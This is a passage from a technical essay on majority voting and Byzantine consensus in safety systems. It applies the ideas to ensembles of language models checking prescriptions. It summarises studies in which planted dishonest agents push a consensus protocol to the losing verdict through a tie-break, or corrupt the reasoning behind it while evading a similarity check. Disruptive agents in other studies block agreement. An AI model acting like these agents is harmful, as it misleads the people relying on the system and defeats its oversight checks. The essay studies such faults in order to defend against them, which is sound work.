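| Two-out-of-two | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two-out-of-three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Two-out-of-three misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms than a single model, while neither two-model rule improves on both. That is a good reason for its popularity, but it isn't the best rule for every purpose. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous. One-out-of-two misses one of them and wrongly rejects about 965 safe prescriptions. Two-out-of-three misses about three and wrongly rejects 72. One-out-of-two therefore raises roughly 500 extra false alarms for each extra error it catches. The pharmacy might accept this if a false alarm means a quick call to the doctor and a missed error could kill, but probably not if every false alarm leaves a patient without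 medicine overnight.

A system may not follow its nominal rule for every kind of fault. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a two-out-of-three safety system that shut down a turbine after only one controller failed. The controller had lost synchronization with the other two over about ten minutes. It then disabled its own outputs, as designed, which forced all the safety channels to their safe values. The logs showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals at the same moment, though there was no emergency. Reliabilityweb counts the shutdown as a success because it put safety before continued operation.

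### Four votes for a plastic bag

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that several AI modules examine the same situation and that a consensus rule choose the action. They imagine a self-driving car with five modules. Four conclude that an object on the road is a harmless plastic bag, and one takes it for a person and votes to brake. The majority wins and the car drives on.

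deVadoss and Artzt present this as the system working properly, but they have stipulated that the object is a bag. If it were a person whom four modules had failed to recognize, the votes would be the same and the car would hit the person. A fair test of the rule has to ask how likely a person is, given those votes.

Suppose each module recognizes a person 95% of the time and mistakes a bag for a person 5% of the time. A vote for "person" then multiplies the odds of a person by 19, and a vote for "bag" divides them by 19. If the odds were even beforehand and the modules err independently, a four-to-one vote for "bag" leaves odds of

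$$\frac{19}{19^4} = \frac{1}{6859}.$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that a person is in its path is above about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is lower, the car should drive on, and the majority rule gives the right answer when most subsystems vote to do so.

Suppose the four modules all use the same camera and tend to make the same mistakes, while the fifth uses radar. In the extreme case, their four votes carry no more information than one, so the evidence is one vote against one. The odds are still even, and the car should certainly brake. deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules with different sensors and algorithms, which would bring the car closer to the first case. But a majority voter keeps the car driving in both cases, because it counts votes without accounting for whether they are independent.

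If the car braked whenever any one of five independent modules detected a person, it would brake for about 23% of plastic bags, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Requiring two votes would cut this to 2.3%, but the car would again ignore a module that was alone in detecting a person. A better design might respond to a single vote by slowing gently while the sensors check again.

### Deciding whether two worded answers agree

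An arbiter can easily count votes for "brake" and "continue", but it can't count votes among free-text answers until something has decided which answers are the same. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that modules first compare *hashes*, short codes computed from their outputs. This works for identical outputs, but a single extra comma changes the hash, and two language models rarely word an answer identically.

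Suppose the pharmacy's models reply to the warfarin case as follows:

- Model A: "Approve, with a clotting test within three days."
- Model B: "Approve and monitor the patient."
- Model C: "Do not dispense before arranging a clotting test."

If the matching step compares verdicts, A and B agree, and the patient gets the antibiotic. If it checks for a clotting test, A and C agree, and the test becomes a condition. The matching step therefore determines the result before the vote begins, which makes it an arbiter and a single point of failure even if the vote itself is flawless.

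Matching can go wrong in the same two ways as a threshold on numbers. A matcher that is too strict treats two wordings of one answer as different and finds no majority, while one that is too loose counts contradictory answers as agreement. Two answers can also each match a third without matching each other. If thermometers read 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 °C and the tolerance is 1 °C, the middle reading agrees with both of the others, but the first and last disagree. Taking the middle value settles this for temperatures, but it doesn't work for three paragraphs of advice because they have no middle value.

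deVadoss and Artzt recognize that outputs may be hard to compare, and suggest reducing them to a common set of actions or labels. The pharmacy could make every model choose between "approve" and "reject". Matching is then trivial, but model A has to drop its condition, and the software no longer learns that two of the models wanted a clotting test.

Wrong answers are also more likely to agree when there are few possible answers. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) distinguishes agreement from correctness for this reason. With only two options, any two wrong models agree. If three independent models are each right 90% of the time, they produce a wrong majority in 2.8% of cases. With ten equally likely wrong answers instead of one, they produce a wrong majority in only 0.3% of cases, and in another 2.5% all three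 answers differ. Most of the errors that would have passed as agreement therefore show up as disagreement. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because models often make the same plausible mistake.

Another option is to have each model fill in a form and then take a majority vote on each field. This can produce an answer that no model gave. Suppose model A recommends 5 ml of syrup X twice a day, model B recommends 10 ml of syrup X once a day, and model C recommends 10 ml of the weaker syrup Y twice a day. The result is 10 ml of syrup X twice a day, double the daily amount that either A or B recommended. A voter should therefore treat fields that depend on one another as a single answer.

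The pharmacy could also ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. This is a narrower task than deciding which answer is right, and easier to test because pharmacists can label pairs of answers as equivalent or not. But the model may miss a "not" or a misplaced decimal point, and then the vote counts a warning as an approval.

### Three-way splits

When a three-way split leaves a majority voter without an output, the designer has to choose what happens next. If the answers have a natural order, the voter can again take the middle value. "Reject", "approve at a lower dose" and "approve" run from most to least cautious, so the voter could pick the lower dose. That is sensible if the models disagree about the dose, but if model C rejected the prescription because the patient is allergic to the drug, a lower dose could still cause a reaction.

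Even with a fourth channel, the vote can split two against two. In Butler's example, two working computers vote to release a parachute and two broken ones vote against it. AP and colleagues prove that if two faults are possible at once, no rule based on the readings alone can settle such a split. Their voter keeps its last good output for a limited time, in case one of the sensors recovers.

Language models can also discuss the question and vote again. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested seven decision rules on groups of three agents, all running the same small Llama 3 model with different expert roles. After a tie, the agents talked for another round and voted again. Approval voting, which lets each agent back any number of answers, reached no decision in 59% of cases, often because the agents approved every answer.

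No rule was best for every task. On murder mysteries that required several steps of reasoning, the voting rules other than approval voting averaged 55% correct, compared with 28% for consensus rules, under which the agents had to converge on one shared answer. On a hard test of knowledge, the consensus rules led 36% to 31%. They also did better on questions that could not be answered from the given text, and unanimity did best. Newer and more varied models may not show gaps of the same size. More discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy overall, so a pharmacy that lets its models argue until they agree may reach decisions more often without improving their accuracy.

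## Channels that tell different voters different things

Triplicated voters, like those in the Saturn computer, protect a system only if all copies receive the same inputs. Suppose the pharmacy runs its majority voter on two servers. Voter 1 controls the cabinet that releases the drugs, and Voter 2 writes the patient's record. Model A approves the antibiotic and model C rejects it. A fault in model B's connection delivers "approve" to Voter 1 and "reject" to Voter 2. Both voters count correctly, but the cabinet releases the drug while the record shows a refusal.

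A channel that sends different information to different voters has a *Byzantine fault*. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll's slides about strange failures in safety-critical electronics, defines this as "any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers".

A language model can cause the same problem even when it is working properly. If each server sends the prescription to model B separately, the two answers may differ, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The pharmacy can instead query the model once and forward the reply to both servers, but then the forwarding program could garble one copy.

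Copies of a voter can also disagree when every channel works. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes how this happens to middle-value voters that block suspicious inputs. Suppose the refrigerator's thermometers read 4.65, 5.0 and 5.35 °C, and each copy of the voter permanently blocks any reading more than 0.4 °C from its last output. The middle reading fluctuates slightly, so copy 1 samples it at 5.1 °C and blocks the lowest thermometer, while copy 2 samples it at 4.9 °C and blocks the highest. Each copy replaces the blocked reading with 5 °C, the middle of the permitted range. If the middle thermometer later falls to 4.7 °C, copy 1 outputs 5.0 °C and copy 2 outputs 4.7 °C.

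### Why three parties are not enough

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many computers it takes to agree on a value when some of them may send conflicting messages. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about an army, which is why such faults are called Byzantine.

A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, but traitors may send anything to anyone, and the commander may be a traitor too. The procedure has to meet two conditions:

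- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

In the pharmacy, model B is the commander and the two voters are the lieutenants. Two lieutenants are too few to solve the problem by telling each other what they received. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 says he received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders.

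If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But Lieutenant 1 gets the same messages if the commander is the traitor, and so must attack in that case too. Lieutenant 2 is then loyal, has received "retreat", and hears from Lieutenant 1 that the order was "attack". By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

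Pease and colleagues prove that three parties cannot solve the problem even with unlimited rounds of messages. Before they published this result, engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them. Lamport and colleagues show that a weaker goal, getting the lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard.

### How four parties manage it

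A third lieutenant makes the problem solvable:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order arrived.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, the lieutenant retreats.

| Traitor | What happens | What each loyal lieutenant collects | Result |
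|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | The commander orders "attack", and Lieutenant 3 relays "retreat" | attack, attack, retreat | Lieutenants 1 and 2 attack |
| Commander | Sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to one | attack, attack, retreat | All three attack |
| Commander | Sends "attack", "retreat" and a meaningless message | attack, retreat, meaningless | All three retreat |

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants relay honestly, so they collect the same three reports and reach the same result. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has one false report and two true ones.

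To tolerate $f$ traitors, an army needs at least

$$n = 3f + 1$$

generals, so two traitors require seven and three require ten. The three-party case explains why. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two. A single traitor would then control only two of the six parts, and the six-general procedure would handle that. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, six cannot cope with two.

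The procedure also takes $f + 1$ rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. Sharing one order takes nine messages among four generals if one may be a traitor, and 156 among seven if two may be.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. If Lieutenant 2 shows Lieutenant 1 a "retreat" order that the commander signed, and Lieutenant 1 holds a signed "attack" order, both know that the commander is the traitor and can retreat by default. A lying lieutenant cannot forge such an order. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. Protecting against accidental faults doesn't require strong cryptography, because a broken circuit is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by chance.

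### A cracked diode on the Space Shuttle

Connecting every computer to the same wire doesn't prevent this problem, as Lamport and colleagues explain. A faulty part can put an intermediate voltage on the wire, between a clear 0 and a clear 1, and some receivers will then read it as 0 and others as 1.

Something similar happened to the Space Shuttle Discovery on May 13, 2008, while technicians were loading propellant for mission STS-124. The shuttle's four main computers ran the same software and compared results. They received data from a remote unit over a shared cable, and a diode in that unit had cracked. According to NASA, the crack turned the diode into a capacitor, which made some pulses on the cable too small. Whether a computer could detect them depended on its receiver's sensitivity, which varies with manufacturing, temperature and supply voltage.

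Bergin (2008) reported in *STS-124* that computer 4 received data that did not match what the others had, so they voted it out. Three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2. Engineers powered both down and queried the remote unit, at which point computer 3 disagreed with computer 1. All four computers were healthy, but no two still agreed. The voting had removed working computers and left the faulty remote unit in place.

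According to NASA's account, four computers were enough to survive this fault, and the fault-handling algorithms were to blame. If the computers had first exchanged the values they received, computer 4 could have detected that the other three had the same value and used it. Even in a two-to-two split, all four would have had the same set of values and used the same default.

It is less clear how dangerous the fault was. Bergin (2008), in *STS-126*, quotes a later presentation in which shuttle managers were told that the system's response was "nominal and per design" and that the separate backup flight software provided protection during ascent and entry. Driscoll thinks switching to the backup manually probably would not have helped. He also warns against any mechanism that lets computers vote each other out, because a Byzantine fault can make healthy computers eliminate one another. He considers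 it safer for a computer to shut itself down, as a self-checking pair does when its two halves disagree.

Engineers had seen the problem decades earlier, when a technician in a laboratory fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a shuttle data cable. The resulting reflections produced strong signals at two of the computers and weak ones at the other two, so the computers split two against two. RVS, a German group that studies computer-related accidents, summarizes a 2003 report by Driscoll and three colleagues on a series of Byzantine faults that almost grounded a type of fly-by-wire airliner.

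A message's timing can divide its receivers just as its voltage can. Researchers irradiated a chip from a data network for cars and aircraft, and it began to send messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted the messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating. A safety rule made the smaller group shut down, but the faulty chip was sometimes in the larger group, where it went on to split the remaining chips.

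### What a consensus protocol guarantees

A procedure like the one for the four generals is a *consensus protocol*. It guarantees *agreement*, meaning that all healthy parties decide alike, but not *correctness*, meaning that their decision is right. If the shuttle's remote unit had clearly sent the same wrong temperature to all four computers, they would have agreed on it. As Lamport and colleagues point out, protecting against wrong readings requires more sensors, and the computers have to agree on each sensor's reading before they compare the readings.

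deVadoss and Artzt, who proposed the vote on the plastic bag, want to run AI models under such protocols. A system that has to tolerate $f$ faulty models would run $3f + 1$ of them, so tolerating a single fault takes about four times the computing power of one model. They suggest combining the answers either with a dedicated voter or through messages that the models' computers exchange among themselves.

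A system with one dedicated voter needs fewer models than one whose models exchange messages. The voter receives one answer from each model, so no model can give two voters different answers, and $2f + 1$ models are enough to outvote $f$ wrong ones. However, the voter is a single point of failure. Exchanging messages removes it, but tolerating one fault then takes four models instead of three.

For the version without a central voter, deVadoss and Artzt recommend Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a protocol from 1999 that works in three phases:

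1. One model acts as leader and sends its proposed answer to the others.
2. All the models tell one another which proposal they received, and each waits until at least $2f + 1$ report the same one.
3. They announce that they are ready to commit, and the answer becomes final for a model once enough others have done so. If the leader fails, the models choose a new one and start again.

With four models and one possible fault, an answer needs three supporters. Any two groups of three share at least two models, at least one of which is healthy. Since a healthy model supports only one answer, two different answers can't both get three supporters. deVadoss and Artzt also describe five models with one possible fault, and suggest acting after "at least 3 (or 4)" sign off. The threshold has to be four, because two groups of three among five may share only one model, and if that model is faulty, it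 can sign both answers.

The pharmacy's cabinet still has to turn several messages into one action. It can wait for $f + 1$ matching answers from different models, since at least one of those models must be healthy. The cabinet therefore contains a small arbiter, although it only has to compare the answers and count the matches.

A wrong answer from the leader is a bigger problem. If the other models only confirm that they all received the same text, the protocol will approve any mistake that the leader sends to everyone. deVadoss and Artzt say the other models should validate the leader's answer. The safety of the result then depends on how well the models recognize one another's mistakes.

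The shuttle also gives the proposal less support than deVadoss and Artzt suggest. They cite its computers, which voted off any member that disagreed, as evidence that the approach works, and they propose restarting or replacing AI models that are often outvoted. But such a rule can remove healthy members, as STS-124 shows.

### Models that are wrong without lying

Most language model errors are ordinary mistakes, not Byzantine faults. A model that misses a drug interaction will usually send the same wrong verdict to every voter. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) therefore treats model errors as incorrect but not adversarial, and uses majority voting with $2f + 1$ agents. It compares these errors to crashes, which is a loose comparison because a crashed computer sends nothing, while a mistaken model still casts a vote. Even so, $2f + 1$ agents are enough when one reliable voter counts the answers.

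A fourth model does reduce wrong answers if the system requires three matching verdicts. For independent models that are each right 90% of the time, the figures are:

| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, two must agree | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Four models, three must agree | 94.8% | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The improvement comes from the stricter threshold, because an ordinary voter that required three matching verdicts out of four would achieve the same without any protocol.

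deVadoss and Artzt argue that AI systems need the stronger protection because a model might produce actively misleading output. An attacker could indeed take over a model or the computer that runs it. But if it tells everyone the same lie, two honest models can outvote it. The protocol is worth its cost only if the system has several voters and a faulty part can send them different messages.

Another proposal is to give more weight to models that report more confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an existing system of this kind for implicitly assuming that faulty agents report their confidence honestly. In the paper's own method, the agents that receive an answer estimate how much to trust it.

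deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if one flaw can affect more than $f$ models. If the patient's record omits warfarin and all four models approve the antibiotic, the protocol only ensures that every healthy server records the same wrong approval. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly the models' errors are correlated and using this to choose which models must approve an action, instead of just counting approvals.

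### A certificate for the losing side

Classical protocols compare values bit by bit, which suits numbers but not paragraphs of advice. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol that issues a signed certificate when enough agents give the same verdict for similar reasons. While auditing it, they found that two dishonest agents could make the losing side win. Of eight honest agents, five judged the evidence for a claim insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. The two dishonest agents joined the three, producing a five-to-five tie. The protocol's published tie-break rule favored "support", and five agents were enough for a certificate.

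Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of code that require a lead of at least one vote. The protocol's mathematical guarantees had held, since none covered the tie-break.

Comparing the agents' reasons was harder. Xu and colleagues tested attacks that kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning behind it. A language model that scored similarity of meaning caught at most 8% of these attacks when set to reject 5% of honest answers. A simpler comparison of the wording caught 38% to 80%. Honest agents' explanations often differed more from one another than from the corrupted ones. When the agents had to use a tighter output format, their explanations became about twenty times more alike, and the attacks were easier to detect.

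### Asking the models to reach agreement themselves

Developers could also skip the protocol and tell the models to agree among themselves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a simple game. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

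The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of four, eight and 16. Of 600 runs without faulty agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, so more capable models may do considerably better. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

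Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptive agents to groups of eight honest ones that ran on the larger model. They report that even one made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number.

The disruptive agents had to send every other agent the same message, so they could not tell different agents different things, which is what makes Byzantine faults hard to handle. Without disrupters, a short program could have solved the game in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest starting number. With one disrupter, every agent could take the median of the nine numbers and get the same result, but that result might be the disrupter's number, which would break the rules.

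*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) measured how much a small amount of ordinary code helps. It gave a similar game to 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama 3.2 model, and added agents instructed to prevent agreement. Under the $3f + 1$ rule, a suitable algorithm could cope with up to seven of these disrupters, but the language models could not. In one set of ten runs, they agreed once with two disrupters and three times with four. With six, they never agreed, even when they had 30 rounds instead of ten.

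Anand and Pappas then put a filter in front of each honest agent. It sorted the proposals and removed as many of the highest and of the lowest as there were disrupters, before the model read the rest. With the filter, the groups agreed in all ten runs with two disrupters and in all ten with four. When there were no disrupters, a filter that always removed six proposals from each end raised agreement from six runs in ten to all ten. The filter removes extreme proposals, and the disrupters had been told to push towards the extremes, so one that proposed moderate numbers might get past it. Like a middle-value voter, the filter works only on answers that can be sorted.

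The mathematical guarantees assume that every healthy party carries out each step exactly. A language model that follows the protocol in conversation may miscount the votes, overlook a message or be swayed by another model's argument. Any of these errors makes it a faulty party. Several models can err in the same round, so the number of faults can exceed $f$ even though nobody has tampered with any of them.

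If ordinary code exchanges the messages and counts the votes, a model contributes only its answer, and a mistake by one model can spoil only one vote. Engineers can also test that code thoroughly or prove that it follows the protocol. They should still not run the same program everywhere without a backup, because one bug could stop every server at once. The shuttle's designers had this problem with four identical computers, so they added a fifth with independently written software.

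## When the majority is wrong

Voting rules and consensus protocols protect a system only while most of its channels are right. If two of three channels make the same mistake, even a majority voter that works perfectly will output the mistake and discard the correct answer.

### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

On November 24, 2008, workers in Perpignan, France, rinsed a newly painted Airbus A320 without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of the three. Three days later the aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the crew was checking the aircraft's systems before its German operator returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand.

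Albright, an aviation writer, reproduces the narrative and findings of the bureau's final report. While the aircraft cruised at 32,000 feet, the water froze, and sensors 1 and 2 stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. They agreed because both had been working until then, so both stuck at the aircraft's cruising angle.

Later in the flight, the pilots tested the functions that keep an A320 from stalling. If the angle of attack gets too large, the computers apply full thrust and limit how far the pilot can raise the nose. To test this, a pilot slows the aircraft until the computers intervene. Airbus's manual specifies an altitude of 14,000 feet for the test, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000.

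The aircraft slowed from 136 to 99 knots and its true angle of attack rose, but sensors 1 and 2 still showed the cruise angle, so the computers did not intervene. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays depended on the same sensors and were too low. Then the stall warning sounded. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. But the computers had moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail all the way to nose-up while the aircraft was slowing, and nobody moved it back. The stabilizer and the thrust together forced the nose up, and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

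The investigators found that sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded. Flight Safety Foundation, in its account of the final report, adds that this sensor triggered the warning. The aircraft therefore had a correct angle reading, which the stall warning used but the stall protection did not.

Airbus explained the reason after a later incident with an A321, a longer aircraft of the same family. As BFU (2015), the German investigation bureau, reports, the flight control computers process the three values as follows:

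1. They continuously compare each value with the average of all three.
2. If one value is too far from the average, they reject the data unit that supplies it.
3. As long as they have not rejected unit 1 or 2, they calculate with those two and ignore the third.

If the Perpignan aircraft used the same logic, sensor 3 could have affected the stall protection only by getting one of the other two rejected. But comparing each reading with the average of all three would have made sensor 3 the outlier. If two sensors are stuck at 4° and the third correctly reads 15°, the average is 7.7°, which is 7.3° from the correct value and only 3.7° from the wrong ones. Whether or not the computers formally rejected sensor 3, its reading would not have affected the stall protection while the other two agreed.

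The crew received no warning that the sensors were stuck, because a monitor that looks for disagreement cannot detect two sensors that fail at the same value. The frozen sensors did make two computers' estimates of the aircraft's weight differ, since one used the angle of attack and the other subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. A small cockpit display then showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but nobody noticed it.

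The investigators also criticized the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for it. The crew might have survived the sensor failure if they had stopped the test at the correct minimum speed or begun it at 14,000 feet.

### The healthy sensor gets the blame

The A321 incident had the same cause but the opposite effect. On November 5, 2014, the aircraft took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board, and sensors 1 and 2 froze at 4.2° and 4.6° during the climb. The largest angle the computers allow shrinks as the aircraft flies faster. When this limit fell below the frozen values, the computers acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and lowered the nose. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and the captain had to pull the stick all the way back to level off.

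According to the BFU, the computers rejected data unit 3, the only one with a correct angle. The fault message also named sensor 3. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary, and the crew did so, but it had no effect. The technicians then examined the three values and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers changed to a mode without this stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

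A person can recognize this fault without knowing which sensors agree. If an angle-of-attack reading stays at exactly 4.2° while the aircraft climbs, turns and changes speed, it is suspicious, even if a second sensor's reading is just as steady.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Identical sensors can freeze in the same way. N-version programming was supposed to avoid this problem in software by having separate teams write the versions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

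Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got different tests, so that testing would not remove the same errors from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program.

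The programs were fairly reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with more than 99% confidence.

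Some of the shared errors were easy to understand. Several programmers who had to compare two angles compared their cosines instead. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so two slightly different angles can have the same rounded cosine. Each programmer had taken this reasonable shortcut without copying from the others.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and other critics objected that the programmers were inexperienced, that the programs had not been tested enough, and that the experiment had not followed the UCLA method. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their critics had also used students in experiments. They said they had tested only whether engineers may calculate the reliability of a multi-version system as if its versions failed independently, and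 had never claimed that using several versions was pointless.

The reply is convincing on that narrow point, because the assumption was general and one clear counterexample makes it unsafe. The objections matter more for the size of the effect, since professional teams with better testing might produce more or less than ten times the expected number of joint failures.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

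Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, they let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input $x$. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

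$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The second, the variance of $\theta$, is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, which makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose that 90% of the pharmacy's prescriptions are easy and each model gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 10% are hard and each model gets 82% of those wrong. A single model is then wrong 10% of the time, as in the earlier examples. The models also err independently on any given prescription, but voting hardly helps:

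| Arrangement | Wrong if all errors are independent | Wrong with easy and hard prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| All three models wrong at once | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Voting removes almost all the errors on the easy prescriptions. It increases errors on the hard ones, because most of the models are wrong and outvote the few that are right. Adding more models brings the overall error rate back up to 10%, where the majority gets every easy prescription right and every hard one wrong.

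The formula assumes that all teams find the same inputs hard. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends it to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A has difficulty $\theta_A(x)$ and method B has difficulty $\theta_B(x)$, the covariance of the two replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. When it is negative, two programs fail together less often than independent ones would, because the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the pharmacy, a language model and a table of drug interactions are more likely to complement each other than two language models trained on much the same text.

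### A ceiling for every vote

The worst cases for an arbiter are those in which no channel has the right answer. The share of such cases is the *co-failure rate*, β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for 67 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An arbiter that can only pass on one of its channels' answers is wrong whenever all of those answers are wrong, so it cannot be right more than $1 - \beta$ of the time. This limit applies to a majority voter, to a selector however intelligent it is, and to a *router*, which decides in advance which model should receive the question. It does not apply to a merging model, which can write an answer that none of its inputs contains.

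β includes cases in which the models give different wrong answers, which an arbiter can at least notice. With only two possible verdicts, no such cases exist.

Developers often measure something else, the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. Chen proves that for three or more models, these correlations cannot determine β. The two invented pools below each contain three models that have checked the same 1,000 prescriptions:

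| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 820 | 780 |
| Exactly one wrong | 60 | 180 |
| Exactly two wrong | 120 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Errors by each model | 100 | 100 |
| Joint errors by each pair | 40 | 40 |
| β | 0% | 4% |
| Best possible selector | 100% right | 96% right |
| Majority vote | 88% right | 96% right |

In both pools, every model is wrong 10% of the time, and every pair is wrong together 4% of the time. The correlation between any two models is therefore the same in both:

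$$\frac{0.04 - 0.1^2}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.33.$$

In Pool 1, at least one model is right on every prescription, but in Pool 2 all three are wrong on 40 prescriptions. A developer who examined only pairs of models could not detect this difference.

Pool 1 has the lower β, which means that a correct answer is nearly always available, but it does worse than the other pool under a majority vote. Two wrong models outvote a correct one on 120 prescriptions, so voting makes more errors than any single model does. The pharmacy should prefer Pool 1 only if its arbiter can often recognize when a lone dissenter is right.

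### How often 67 models fail together

Chen gave the 67 models 330 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test, and every model got the same 17 wrong. The share of problems that all the models got wrong, β, was therefore 0.052, so no vote, router or selector over these models could have got more than 94.8% right. The best single model got 83.6%.

Chen also tried to predict β from pairwise correlations alone. A standard statistical model, fitted to the joint error rate of every pair, gave 0.023, less than half the observed rate. A simpler version with one average correlation gave 0.021. This version was accurate for groups of two models but increasingly underestimated β as the groups grew. Chen attributes the difference to problems that all the models get wrong, an extreme case of Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs.

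Seventeen is a small number of events, and the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081, so the true rate could be only slightly above the prediction. Chen also found joint failures on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems and on five of 63 programming problems given to 18 models, but these counts are small too. The result also depends on the type of correlation used. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong type and concluded that β was 32 times the predicted rate instead of about 2.5 times.

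The 5.2% figure probably overstates how often today's strongest systems would fail together on this test. Chen left out models built purely for long reasoning, and DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its reasoning model R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500. An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure by all 67 models. For the programming problems, Chen reduced this risk by keeping only problems where the grader accepted a known correct solution.

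But β stays the same or rises when a developer uses fewer models. Any three of the 67 would all have failed on at least those 17 problems, and probably on more.

Question format had a large effect on how often every model failed. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Chen then removed the answer options from the same questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 failed on ten of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). Five language models graded those answers by majority vote. Combining their grades in the most lenient way would reduce the ten joint failures to three, and the strictest way would raise them to 19.

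A likely reason is that, among dozens of models, one will often guess the right option. The ceiling is then close to 100%, but an arbiter has no good reason to pick the lucky model. The pharmacy would have the same problem with "approve" and "reject". Three models guessing at random would all be wrong only one time in eight, so β would be 12.5% even on prescriptions they knew nothing about.

### One model with the decisive fact

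A majority can also be wrong because its members lack information that another member has. Psychologists test this in human groups with *hidden profiles*. They give every member some facts that favor the worse option, and give individual members different facts that together favor the better one. The group succeeds only if its members mention their private facts and the others take them seriously.

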